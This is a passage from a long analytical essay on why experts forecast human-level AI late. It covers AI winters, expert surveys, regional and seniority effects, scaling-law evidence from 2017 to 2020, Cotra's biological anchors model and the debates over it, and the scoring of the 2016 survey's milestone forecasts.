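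Published forecasts also became rare. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power. But the collection is incomplete, since Muehlhauser came across several other forecasts in his reading. Researchers may also stop naming dates in public without changing their minds.

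Slow progress could have caused both the winters and the longer forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would overtake people in about 1978. By 1970 he had changed this to about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24 before the funding cuts of 1973, presumably because machines had not improved as fast as he had hoped. Other researchers could have revised their dates in the same way without considering funding or reputation.

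### Who cited the past as a reason for caution

Some documents from the 2010s do give past failures as a reason for caution. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), US officials endorsed what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades." A footnote to this claim warns of "a long history of excessive optimism about AI." Its two examples are Simon's forecast that a computer would be the best chess player within ten years (it took 40) and early hopes for automatic translation.

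The Council took its date from the experts, so the footnote can't show why the experts believed it. The Council also argued that decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. The footnote mentions only the times experts expected too much, although the Council notes on the page before that progress since about 2010 had surprised AI experts, who had expected too little. On a well-known image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

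The chess example is also a weak argument for a very distant date. Simon's chess forecast was too short by a factor of four. Applying the same correction to his 1960 prediction, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, gives 2040, about two decades before the 2016 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence. One correction factor is a poor basis for a forecast, but the example shows that a technology can miss its enthusiasts' deadlines by a wide margin and still be fairly close.

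A month earlier, a panel of 17 AI experts and scholars from other fields had published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They were just as sceptical about general AI, but mainly because of the systems of the day. They wrote that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application took years of specialized research. In a historical appendix, they blamed the AI winter on methods that had too little contact with real-world data and relied too much on true-or-false logic.

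The panel expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon, and to help make traffic jams obsolete in a typical North American city by 2030. If its members had feared hype in general, they would probably have been more cautious about cars too. But they may still have been wary of the particular kind of claim that had embarrassed their field before.

Individual researchers seldom mentioned the past. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects about 70 remarks by people who took Müller and Bostrom's survey. Only one, from an anonymous respondent, directly cites the field's record: "Previous experience has shown that the AI expectations were very ambitious." Another respondent had attended conferences since the 1990s and seen no significant progress towards AGI. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, worried about obstacles nobody had yet thought of. He compared AI to David Hilbert's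 plan to mechanize mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that it could not fully succeed. Müller and Bostrom had not asked for reasons, so the scarcity of comments about the winters is only weak evidence that the winters did not influence the forecasts.

### A survey from before the Lighthill report

If the winters created long timelines, forecasts made before them should have been short. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the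 question until 2005.

Researchers in 1972 were no more optimistic than their successors. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that their median forecast was 50 years, while most later surveys gave 30 to 40. But the 1972 respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who expected 35 years may have chosen 50.

The poll does not show what researchers would have thought without earlier setbacks. By 1972 the US government had cancelled its funding for machine translation, and a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks had helped to cut off funding for that approach. Researchers may also have had reasons to sound cautious. In June 1972 ten men, including Michie, met in Italy to discuss the possible threats from machines with human-level intelligence. They said it was too early to speculate about how their research would affect society.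 *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and that threats to funding were part of the motive. If so, concern about funding influenced what at least some researchers said about the future before the main cuts came.

Although the expected wait did not lengthen between the two surveys, the expected date moved back by almost four decades. The median respondent in 1972 expected human-level AI by 2022, while the 2016 survey's median date was about 2061. If researchers had kept to the old date, they would have forecast a wait of six years in 2016. The winters may have contributed to the shift, as may decades of slow progress and the stricter definition used in 2016. The 1972 poll shows that researchers could reach long timelines without the Lighthill report or the collapse of expert systems, but it can't rule out that these events lengthened later forecasts.

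### Did senior researchers give later dates?

If AI winters affected researchers as bad markets affect investors, senior researchers should have given later dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues tested for this in the 2016 survey. They measured seniority as years since starting a PhD and estimated how it related to the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing, controlling for citations, gender, region and the form of the question.

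The coefficient was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131. Seniority was in standardized units, and one unit normally means one standard deviation. A researcher one unit more senior would therefore have given a wait about 10% longer, but the p-value was 0.47, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The 95% range for the multiplier is

exp(0.097 ± 1.96 × 0.131) ≈ 0.85 to 1.42.

If a junior researcher forecast 40 years, the typical forecast from someone one unit more senior could have been anywhere from 34 to 57 years. At the upper end of that range, someone two units more senior would have forecast twice the junior researcher's wait. The survey found no sign that seniority had a strong effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

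In the 2019 survey, by contrast, more experienced people gave slightly shorter waits. Zhang and colleagues measured experience as years since a first degree and found a coefficient of −0.089 (standard error 0.077), which was not significant either. If they standardized the variable in the same way, the 95% range runs from 21% shorter to 6% longer, so any effect that lengthened forecasts was probably small.

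Both samples were probably too young to show much about the effect of living through an AI winter. The median respondent in 2016 had worked for only six years, since about 2010. Anyone who had worked during the decline of expert systems, which lasted until about 1993, would have had a career of at least 23 years. The regression therefore mostly compares people who started their careers after that winter with one another.

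Respondents' short careers limit how far veterans could have lengthened the overall forecast. If a tenth of respondents were veterans and all of them gave dates later than the median, excluding them would move the median only to what had been the 45th percentile. Most of the long forecasts came from people who had never seen expert systems fail.

Whether researchers lived through a winter depends on when it ended. Haigh thinks the winter that began with the expert-systems collapse lasted two decades, in which case many of the 2016 respondents had started work during its last years. But when asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or second half of their career, 67% said the second and only 10% the first. If recent experience matters most, as it did for investors, this speedup should have shortened their forecasts.

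Stories about the winters could still have influenced everyone. If all students heard the same warnings, junior and senior researchers would be equally cautious, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the effect. Neither survey included questions about what people knew of the field's history, so this version of the claim remains largely untested.

Later forecasts suggest that any influence the winters had was not very rigid. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the expert forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys only a year apart, and the forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers still remembered the winters at the time of the second survey. Their inherited caution may have made them want more evidence before changing their forecasts, but it did not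 stop them from changing once they had seen enough.

### The gap between Asia and North America

In 2016, region predicted respondents' forecasts much better than seniority did. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those with first degrees from North America. China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were slightly further apart, with medians of 28 and 76 years.

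One possible explanation is that American researchers inherited a memory of the winters that Chinese researchers did not. The best-known booms and funding cuts took place in the United States and Britain, although Japan's Fifth Generation project was also a famous disappointment. Another possibility is that people from the two regions differ in their general optimism about technology. The survey's other questions can be used to roughly compare these explanations.

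| What respondents had to date | North America (years) | Asia (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 74 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Full automation of labour | 168.6 | 104.2 | 1.6 |
| Automation of AI research | 123.6 | 109.0 | 1.1 |
| Automation of surgery | 41.0 | 31.4 | 1.3 |
| Automation of retail sales | 20.2 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Automation of truck driving | 10.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

Memories of failed promises about thinking machines should affect forecasts of general intelligence most. The gap between the two groups is largest for HLMI and almost disappears for truck driving. But the groups are also close on AI research, which is extremely demanding intellectually, and far apart on retail sales, which played no part in the winters. General optimism about technology doesn't fit well either, since it should have shortened the Asian forecast for truck driving too. Perhaps the groups had different ideas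 of what the jobs involve, or the smaller differences are noise.

Respondents' graduate training is evidence against the idea that an inherited professional memory of the AI winters explains the gap between Asian and North American forecasts. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, and many of those who took it in Asia were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. All the respondents had published at the same two conferences. Researchers presumably learn their field's folklore mainly from supervisors and colleagues, so those who moved to North America should have picked up much of the local caution. If a gap remains after such a move, it more likely comes from something people learned earlier. Comparing those who moved with those who stayed would be a better test, but the survey has no separate figures for them.

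The size of the gap is also uncertain. Respondents from Asia again predicted shorter waits in 2019. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 49% shorter, but the coefficient in their table works out to 38%. They also warn that none of their significant results, including this one, would remain significant after a correction for the number of variables they tested. A real difference is fairly likely because two surveys agree, but the surveys do little to explain it.

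### Was the remembered history accurate?

If researchers did learn caution from the past, they learned it from a simplified version of what had happened. The most famous example of early hype is a 1970 article in Life magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up." Another researcher Darrach interviewed complained of imaginary quotations, and Muehlhauser found several obvious errors in the article, which even called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing."

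Minsky did make a bold forecast in 1967, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything as strong as HLMI when he wrote of "any work that a man can do". He doubts it because, in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some face-to-face services and in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

Other prominent scientists had been sceptical all along. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future," if it ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests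 that sceptics had less reason to write one. Later researchers may therefore have remembered a few bold predictions as the opinion of the whole field.

The boom of the 1980s was even less relevant to AGI. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. The 1982 Fortune article opened by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but concluded that computer "thought" would need many more years of work to rise above "the idiot level". When expert systems disappointed their buyers, the forecast that failed was about a type of product. Few people had predicted human-level AI during the boom, so anyone who counted this as a second failed prediction of it was mistaken.

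Some caution was still justified. Several of the field's founders, who knew more about AI than almost anyone, were among the optimists and were badly wrong. That is a good reason to give little weight to a confident announcement, but it is not by itself a reason to forecast a later date. Suppose leading researchers are equally likely to announce that AGI is twenty years away whether or not it is. Their announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who gave that timeline a 10% chance beforehand should stay at 10%. Going lower is justified only if the failures showed that the problem was harder than people had thought.

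The old failures did show this in the 1960s, as Good's revised dates suggest, but they were failures of particular methods on very weak computers. In 1961 Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster. How much the old failures revealed about deep learning depends on whether the obstacle was the methods, the hardware or something no program could overcome, and we cannot tell that from the history alone.

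### Optimists choose to work on AI

Career choice worked in the opposite direction, because people who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to enter the field. Researchers may therefore be too optimistic as a group even if each reasons carefully. Sam Freed, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wrote in the comments that PT-AI collected that he would not be working on human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future. Another respondent, Mark Bishop, suspected that the sample was too optimistic.

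AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate the size of this effect from public predictions. AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who seemed more optimistic than people outside the field. AI Impacts concludes that such predictions are probably too early by something like decades. It acknowledges that the samples outside AI were small, and that AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more.

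Surveys of the public don't fit this pattern. The non-experts in Walsh's poll expected HLMI sooner than the specialists did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* compared the American public with the researchers of 2016 and also found a difference, which it describes as too large for different definitions to explain. Selection may therefore explain why AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers without making the whole field more optimistic than the public.

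Selection also complicates the results on seniority. After a winter, researchers who had lost hope were probably the most likely to leave, so the veterans who answered in 2016 may have been unusually optimistic from the start. Suppose the memory of the winter lengthened each veteran's forecast by 30%, while the departure of pessimists shortened the group's average by 23%. The two effects would cancel (1.30 × 0.77 ≈ 1), and the survey would find no relationship with seniority despite the winter's effect on forecasts. A better test would follow the same people from before a winter until after it, including those who left the field.

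## Whether the effect of scale could have been foreseen before 2020

If researchers underreacted to deep learning, whether because of the AI winters or for another reason, they must have had evidence they failed to use. The best candidate is evidence about scaling, which means improving models by increasing their size, data and computation rather than by using a new kind of method. Much of the progress in language models since 2020 has come from scaling.

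Most of this evidence is newer than the best-known long forecasts. Grace and colleagues closed their survey in June 2016, about 18 months before the first broad study of how neural networks' errors shrink with more data, so their respondents could not have taken that study into account. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in late 2019 had more evidence, but they still expected HLMI to take 41 years.

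### Predictable errors in 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks to translate, recognize speech, classify images and predict the next word or character of a text. For each task they took samples of the training data, each about twice as large as the one before, and looked for the model size that suited each sample best. They then measured the errors on new examples. In every task the errors followed a power law,

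error = a × m^(−b),

where m is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and b determines how fast the error falls. Under a power law, each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). For predicting the next word, b was 0.0656. Doubling the amount of text therefore multiplied the error by 2^(−0.0656) ≈ 0.956, a reduction of 4.4%, and the next doubling removed 4.4% of what was left.

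Changes to a network's design lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper, while more data and larger models brought steady gains, which made progress easier to plan. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier hint of this pattern, a 2001 study in which a simpler language program's errors also seemed to follow a power law as the training text grew towards a billion words.

But b varied greatly between tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, so small differences in b greatly change the amount needed.

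| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |

Someone who read these results in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that scaling would soon give excellent speech recognition and do little for language. The largest sample in the next-word experiment was 40% of a billion-word collection, and halving the error reached with that sample would have taken about 16 trillion words. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended such curves to target levels of accuracy and also found that language needed the most data. The early evidence supported scaling in general but suggested that language models were its least promising use, although they later gained a great deal from it.

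### The growth of computation in 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimates how much computation went into training well-known AI systems. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

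The OpenAI researchers wrote that, in many areas, more computation seemed to improve performance predictably. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth in computation would stop soon, because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars. But they also said that past growth could not show how long the trend would last or what it would lead to. In a later addendum, they extended the record back to 1959 and found that the AI winters had little effect on how much computation researchers used.

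Two months after the analysis appeared, Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the trend could continue before the largest experiments became unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so if the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about four years, and the US government, spending 1% of GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper specialized chips might add three or four years.

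Carey also calculated which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. Using a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, he found that 3.5 more years of growth would be enough to simulate a human brain for 18 years, roughly the time a person takes to grow up. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, it might then match an adult. But estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of more than 100 billion, and by the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used enough computation to reach this milestone. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so reaching such a milestone did not guarantee general intelligence.

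He suggested the simpler check of asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought the remaining distance was greater should expect AGI to be more than six years away.

The figures in OpenAI's analysis could support either short or long timelines. *On AI and Compute*, a response to that analysis, begins with the first impression that powerful AI must be closer than people think. Yet if recent advances had needed a 300,000-fold increase in computation, and nobody could afford such an increase again, progress should soon have slowed down. A researcher who expected a slowdown for this reason was taking the new evidence into account.

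The trend also turned out to be slower than it had looked. Training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³. Tenfold yearly growth would have produced a training run more than a hundred times larger than AlphaGo Zero's by 2020. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* later estimated a doubling time of about six months, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months, and warned that many analyses based on the OpenAI figures had predicted developments about twice as fast as they should have. It was therefore correct to discount the 2018 trend somewhat.

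### Sutton's essay and GPT-2 in 2019

In *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation" had beaten methods that built in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He explained that researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in what people know about chess or speech look like the best way to improve a program. Within a few years, however, much more computation becomes available and a more general method outperforms the specialized program.

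A researcher who accepted this argument had good reason to doubt that AI needed built-in rules or concepts. But the argument did not include an estimate of how much computation would be enough for AGI, so it gave no date. Moravec and Kurzweil had also based their forecasts on the falling price of computing, so researchers who had rejected those forecasts already knew the premise.

A month before Sutton's essay, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. It had learned to do this by predicting the next piece of text on web pages. GPT-2 provided better evidence than Sutton's argument did that simple training on a large scale could produce broad ability with language. But it was only one model, and producing coherent text did not show that it could reason or plan.

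### The scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020

The evidence became much stronger in January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported results from language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns. The error followed a power law in each of model size, data and computation, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Some of these trends covered a more than ten-million-fold range. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the error by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95.

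The error here, or "loss", is lower when the model gives the real text a higher probability. If the loss is 3, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of e^(−3), or 5.0%. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss to 2.85 and raises the probability to 5.8%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

These results made language look more promising than the 2017 study had. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that big models might matter more than big data. They found that larger models learn more from each example, so a developer with ten times the computation should use a model about five times larger and only twice as much data.

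"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" raised the main doubt about its own results, which was whether a lower loss would keep making models better at useful tasks. It also suggested that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden gains in ability. A forecaster could now predict the loss of a much larger model, but not whether that model could do a person's job.

The law also could not hold indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at about 9 × 10²³ training operations, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, used a little over a third of that amount, so the law could not support extrapolating much further than GPT-3.

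GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern, who became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, recalled that most people, Gwern included, were surprised that such an increase in size still improved results. Gwern also named Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ilya Sutskever among those whose fringe views had predicted the course of deep learning well. Someone could therefore have foreseen the effect of scale before 2020, but only by trusting a minority theory that GPT-3 had not yet tested.

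### A long forecast that accepted scaling

If doubts about scaling were the main cause of long timelines, people who accepted scaling should have given early dates. The best test of this is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Yudkowsky attacked with Platt's law. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike AGI, TAI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities.

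Cotra estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She raised this to 10¹⁶ for the model because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then used this speed and published scaling results, including those of Kaplan and Hestness, to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and need roughly 10¹³ training examples.

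The cost then depended on how long the model had to act before it found out whether it had done well. She called this the horizon. If it is H seconds, training takes about

10³⁰ × H operations.

Predicting the next word has a horizon of about one second, which gives 10³⁰ operations. A task that takes a little over a day has a horizon of 10⁵ seconds and needs 10³⁵ operations. Some scientific research might take years to show results and need far more.

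Cotra gave 65% of the weight to brain-sized networks with short, medium or long horizons. The remaining 35% covered other possibilities, including that training would take only as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, or as much as all animal brains performed during evolution (more than 10⁴⁰ operations). She gave 10% to the chance that none of her estimates would be enough.

She compared this range of requirements with what a developer could afford in each year. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it approached a limit set by the size of the economy. She also expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years.

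According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that her own view was similar, with a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

This is close to the dates in the surveys, even though Cotra expected scaling to continue and training budgets to rise far more than most forecasters did, including the superforecasters who considered the question two years later. Long timelines could therefore come from thinking that AI still had very far to go, as well as from disbelief in scaling.

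### How much of the wait came from discounted evidence

In 2026 Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He argues that its main weakness was the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. GPT-3's training took on the order of 10²³ operations, so a requirement of 10³⁵ was about 12 orders of magnitude away, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, closing it takes

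12 / log₁₀(g) years.

According to Alexander, Cotra expected a growth rate of 3.6, but later data from Epoch AI showed a rate of 10.7. The first rate implies a wait of about 22 years, and the second about 12.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the best program of 2019 could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed in 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra used a slower rate of about 1.3-fold. Using 1.7 instead, with everything else unchanged, raises yearly growth from 3.6-fold to 4.7-fold and shortens the wait to about 18 years.

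However, a rate of 3.6 is probably too high for Cotra's forecast. Her long-run rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to about 2.4. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of computation without algorithmic gains, so he may have confused that growth with her forecast. A rate of 2.4 gives a wait of 32 years from 2020, which matches her model's median of 2052.

| Growth in effective compute | Wait if Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth | Wait if she expected 2.4-fold growth |
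|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | 22 years | 32 years |
| The same, with algorithmic gains of 1.7-fold | 18 years | 24 years |
| As later measured (10.7-fold) | 12 years | 12 years |

In either column, restoring the study's figure closes just under 40% of the gap between the expected wait and the wait based on later measurements. This is only an illustration, because Cotra used a range of requirements and growth rates that changed over time. But it suggests that less than half of the gap arose because she discounted the evidence she had.

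She applied the discount because many researchers had worked directly on reducing the compute needed for image recognition, whereas nobody could yet test whether a new algorithm did the same for transformative AI. She added that such a system might need separate improvements in vision, language and movement. These concerns were sensible, but the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the possible reductions in compute, while algorithms for the most advanced systems improved about threefold a year.

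Cotra could not have used that later research, but she could have allowed for more uncertainty. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model and that many readers would want to change her figure. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the result depended heavily on a few such guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that the model used fixed values for important growth rates instead of ranges. Wider ranges would have put more probability on early dates, even if the median had stayed near 2050.

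In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, explained why he also lowered his forecast. He wrote that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would have translated that into a 60–65% chance that it would arrive by then, but here he said 50% because he thought that people who predicted such a large change had a burden of proof. Aaronson later regretted the same kind of caution, though Karnofsky made a smaller adjustment and stated it openly.

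### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with Moravec's 1988 prediction, based on a comparison with the brain, that strong AI would arrive by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake in more detail. He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that the brain's use of computation is almost no guide to what a program will need. He noted that Cotra's method could require ten trillion times as much computation as the earlier estimates, which had simply matched one human brain.

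Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that needed far less computation than anything available in 2020. Cotra allowed for gradual improvement in algorithms, but he thought a change of method could make her calculation irrelevant. If he had to say which way her forecast was wrong, he would say it was too late.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. In his view, her method gave rough limits on reasonable timelines. Nobody expected developers to build transformative AI exactly as she had modelled, and a breakthrough or a shortage of suitable training data could make the date much earlier or later. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and could understand someone who said 40% or 50%.

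This answers the charge that Cotra claimed to know how AGI would arrive, but if the calculation provides only rough limits, the 2050 median needs other support. The wide range that Karnofsky accepted for 2036 better describes what people could infer in 2020.

Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's forecast was too late has held up better than his reasoning for it. Progress since 2020 has come largely from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms for neural networks, as Cotra assumed. Even in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long from there. Alexander defends him on different grounds, arguing that if neural networks had been on course to reach AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would have had decades to find something better, so the forecast should have been earlier than one based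 on neural networks alone.

### The 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy

In 2025 Yudkowsky asked publicly whether Open Philanthropy had let bad forecasts control its grants before ChatGPT. He believed its leaders had promoted a median forecast of about 30 years to AGI and given too little weight to people who expected it sooner. Cotra's report carried a notice that it did not represent the organization's institutional view. Yudkowsky replied that staff had told him in person that the report's view was the sort that would guide funding decisions.

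People familiar with Open Philanthropy disputed this. One said that many of its staff had expected AGI within 30 years, and that most of its AI safety funding had probably gone to work aimed at shorter timelines or greater danger than Yudkowsky described. Another recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the organization took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret. They feared saying so openly would attract others to AI without making them worry about its risks. If this single recollection is accurate, some published forecasts from the period gave later dates than people privately expected.

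Others defended the forecast. One commenter wrote that 2050 had been a reasonable starting point, because even senior researchers at OpenAI had been unsure that their methods would scale. Another doubted that Cotra's dates now looked worse than Yudkowsky's, since in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Alexander says that Yudkowsky did not mean the odds entirely seriously, so the bet is a poor guide to his real forecast.

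The best evidence that someone could have done better came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He said he went through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time she released it, changed the values he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky counted this against the method. He argued that if the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050, people were choosing the answer first and then finding numbers to fit. Kokotajlo denied this and said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

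Kokotajlo's result shows that 2030 was a defensible answer in 2020, but it does not make 2050 unreasonable. It counts more against the range that Cotra considered plausible, which covered medians from 2040 to 2080 and so excluded a date that a careful reader reached with her own model.

### Was the forecast a near miss?

In his 2026 review, Alexander is fairly generous to Cotra, pointing out that correcting two growth rates, or even just the one for algorithms, would have brought her forecast close to today's expectations. A fuller recalculation supports him. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

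One published reply argues that this gives the method too much credit. Estimates with many steps can work well when each step is roughly right. If five independent guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. But the method fails if one step has no connection to reality. The reply's main example is Cotra's estimate based on evolution, in which nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation. Since individual worms' nervous systems had little to do with how people evolved, the critic saw no reason to trust the other estimates based on the same reasoning.

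Alexander had already noted that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the date. The critic replied that a government would not trust an economist whose forecast averaged two absurd scenarios, even if the average looked sensible. This is a fair complaint about the method, but it matters less for explaining the late date, because Alexander is right that the extreme estimates did little to cause it.

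The critic and Alexander also disagree about whether scaling continued in the form that Cotra expected. Since 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them do more computation while answering a question. The critic sees this as the kind of change that Yudkowsky had predicted, and notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander accepts that this broke the trend but thinks the break was too small to explain much of the error. Another commenter agrees, arguing that extra computation at the time of answering soon costs more than hiring a person.

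## Whether forecasters also dated nearer milestones too late

If a general bias made researchers date AGI too late, it should also have affected their forecasts for the next few years, many of which can now be checked. The 2016 survey provides the closest test, because the researchers who forecast HLMI also dated 32 narrower milestones.

### The first scoring of the 2016 milestones

Levermore scored these answers in February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders see only what laboratories publish, so he assumed that a task had become feasible a year before an AI publicly did it. He therefore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, but put the true number between 7 and 15 because the grading was partly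 subjective.

To find out how many milestones respondents had expected, he estimated from the median answers how likely each had seemed and added up the probabilities:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.4.

Respondents had expected about 9 milestones and AI reached 10, so as a group they were not too late.

Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. If their dates had generally been too late, moving them all closer would have improved the score. Levermore found that shortening every wait by a factor of 1.2 worsened the score to 0.24, and shortening it by a factor of 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Lengthening the waits by the same factors gave 0.25 and 0.27. Another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gives 0.19 for the forecasters' original dates, which again scored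 better than all the alternatives.

This test is crude because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities that respondents had dated. A task with a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10 therefore counted as 10%. Repeating the calculation from his published table gives a score of 0.21 for the dates respondents gave and 0.23 for waits shortened by 1.2. The whole difference comes from Angry Birds, where the shift turns a wrong forecast of 50% into a wrong forecast of 90%. The scoring shows no sign that the dates were too late, but it could not have detected a small bias.

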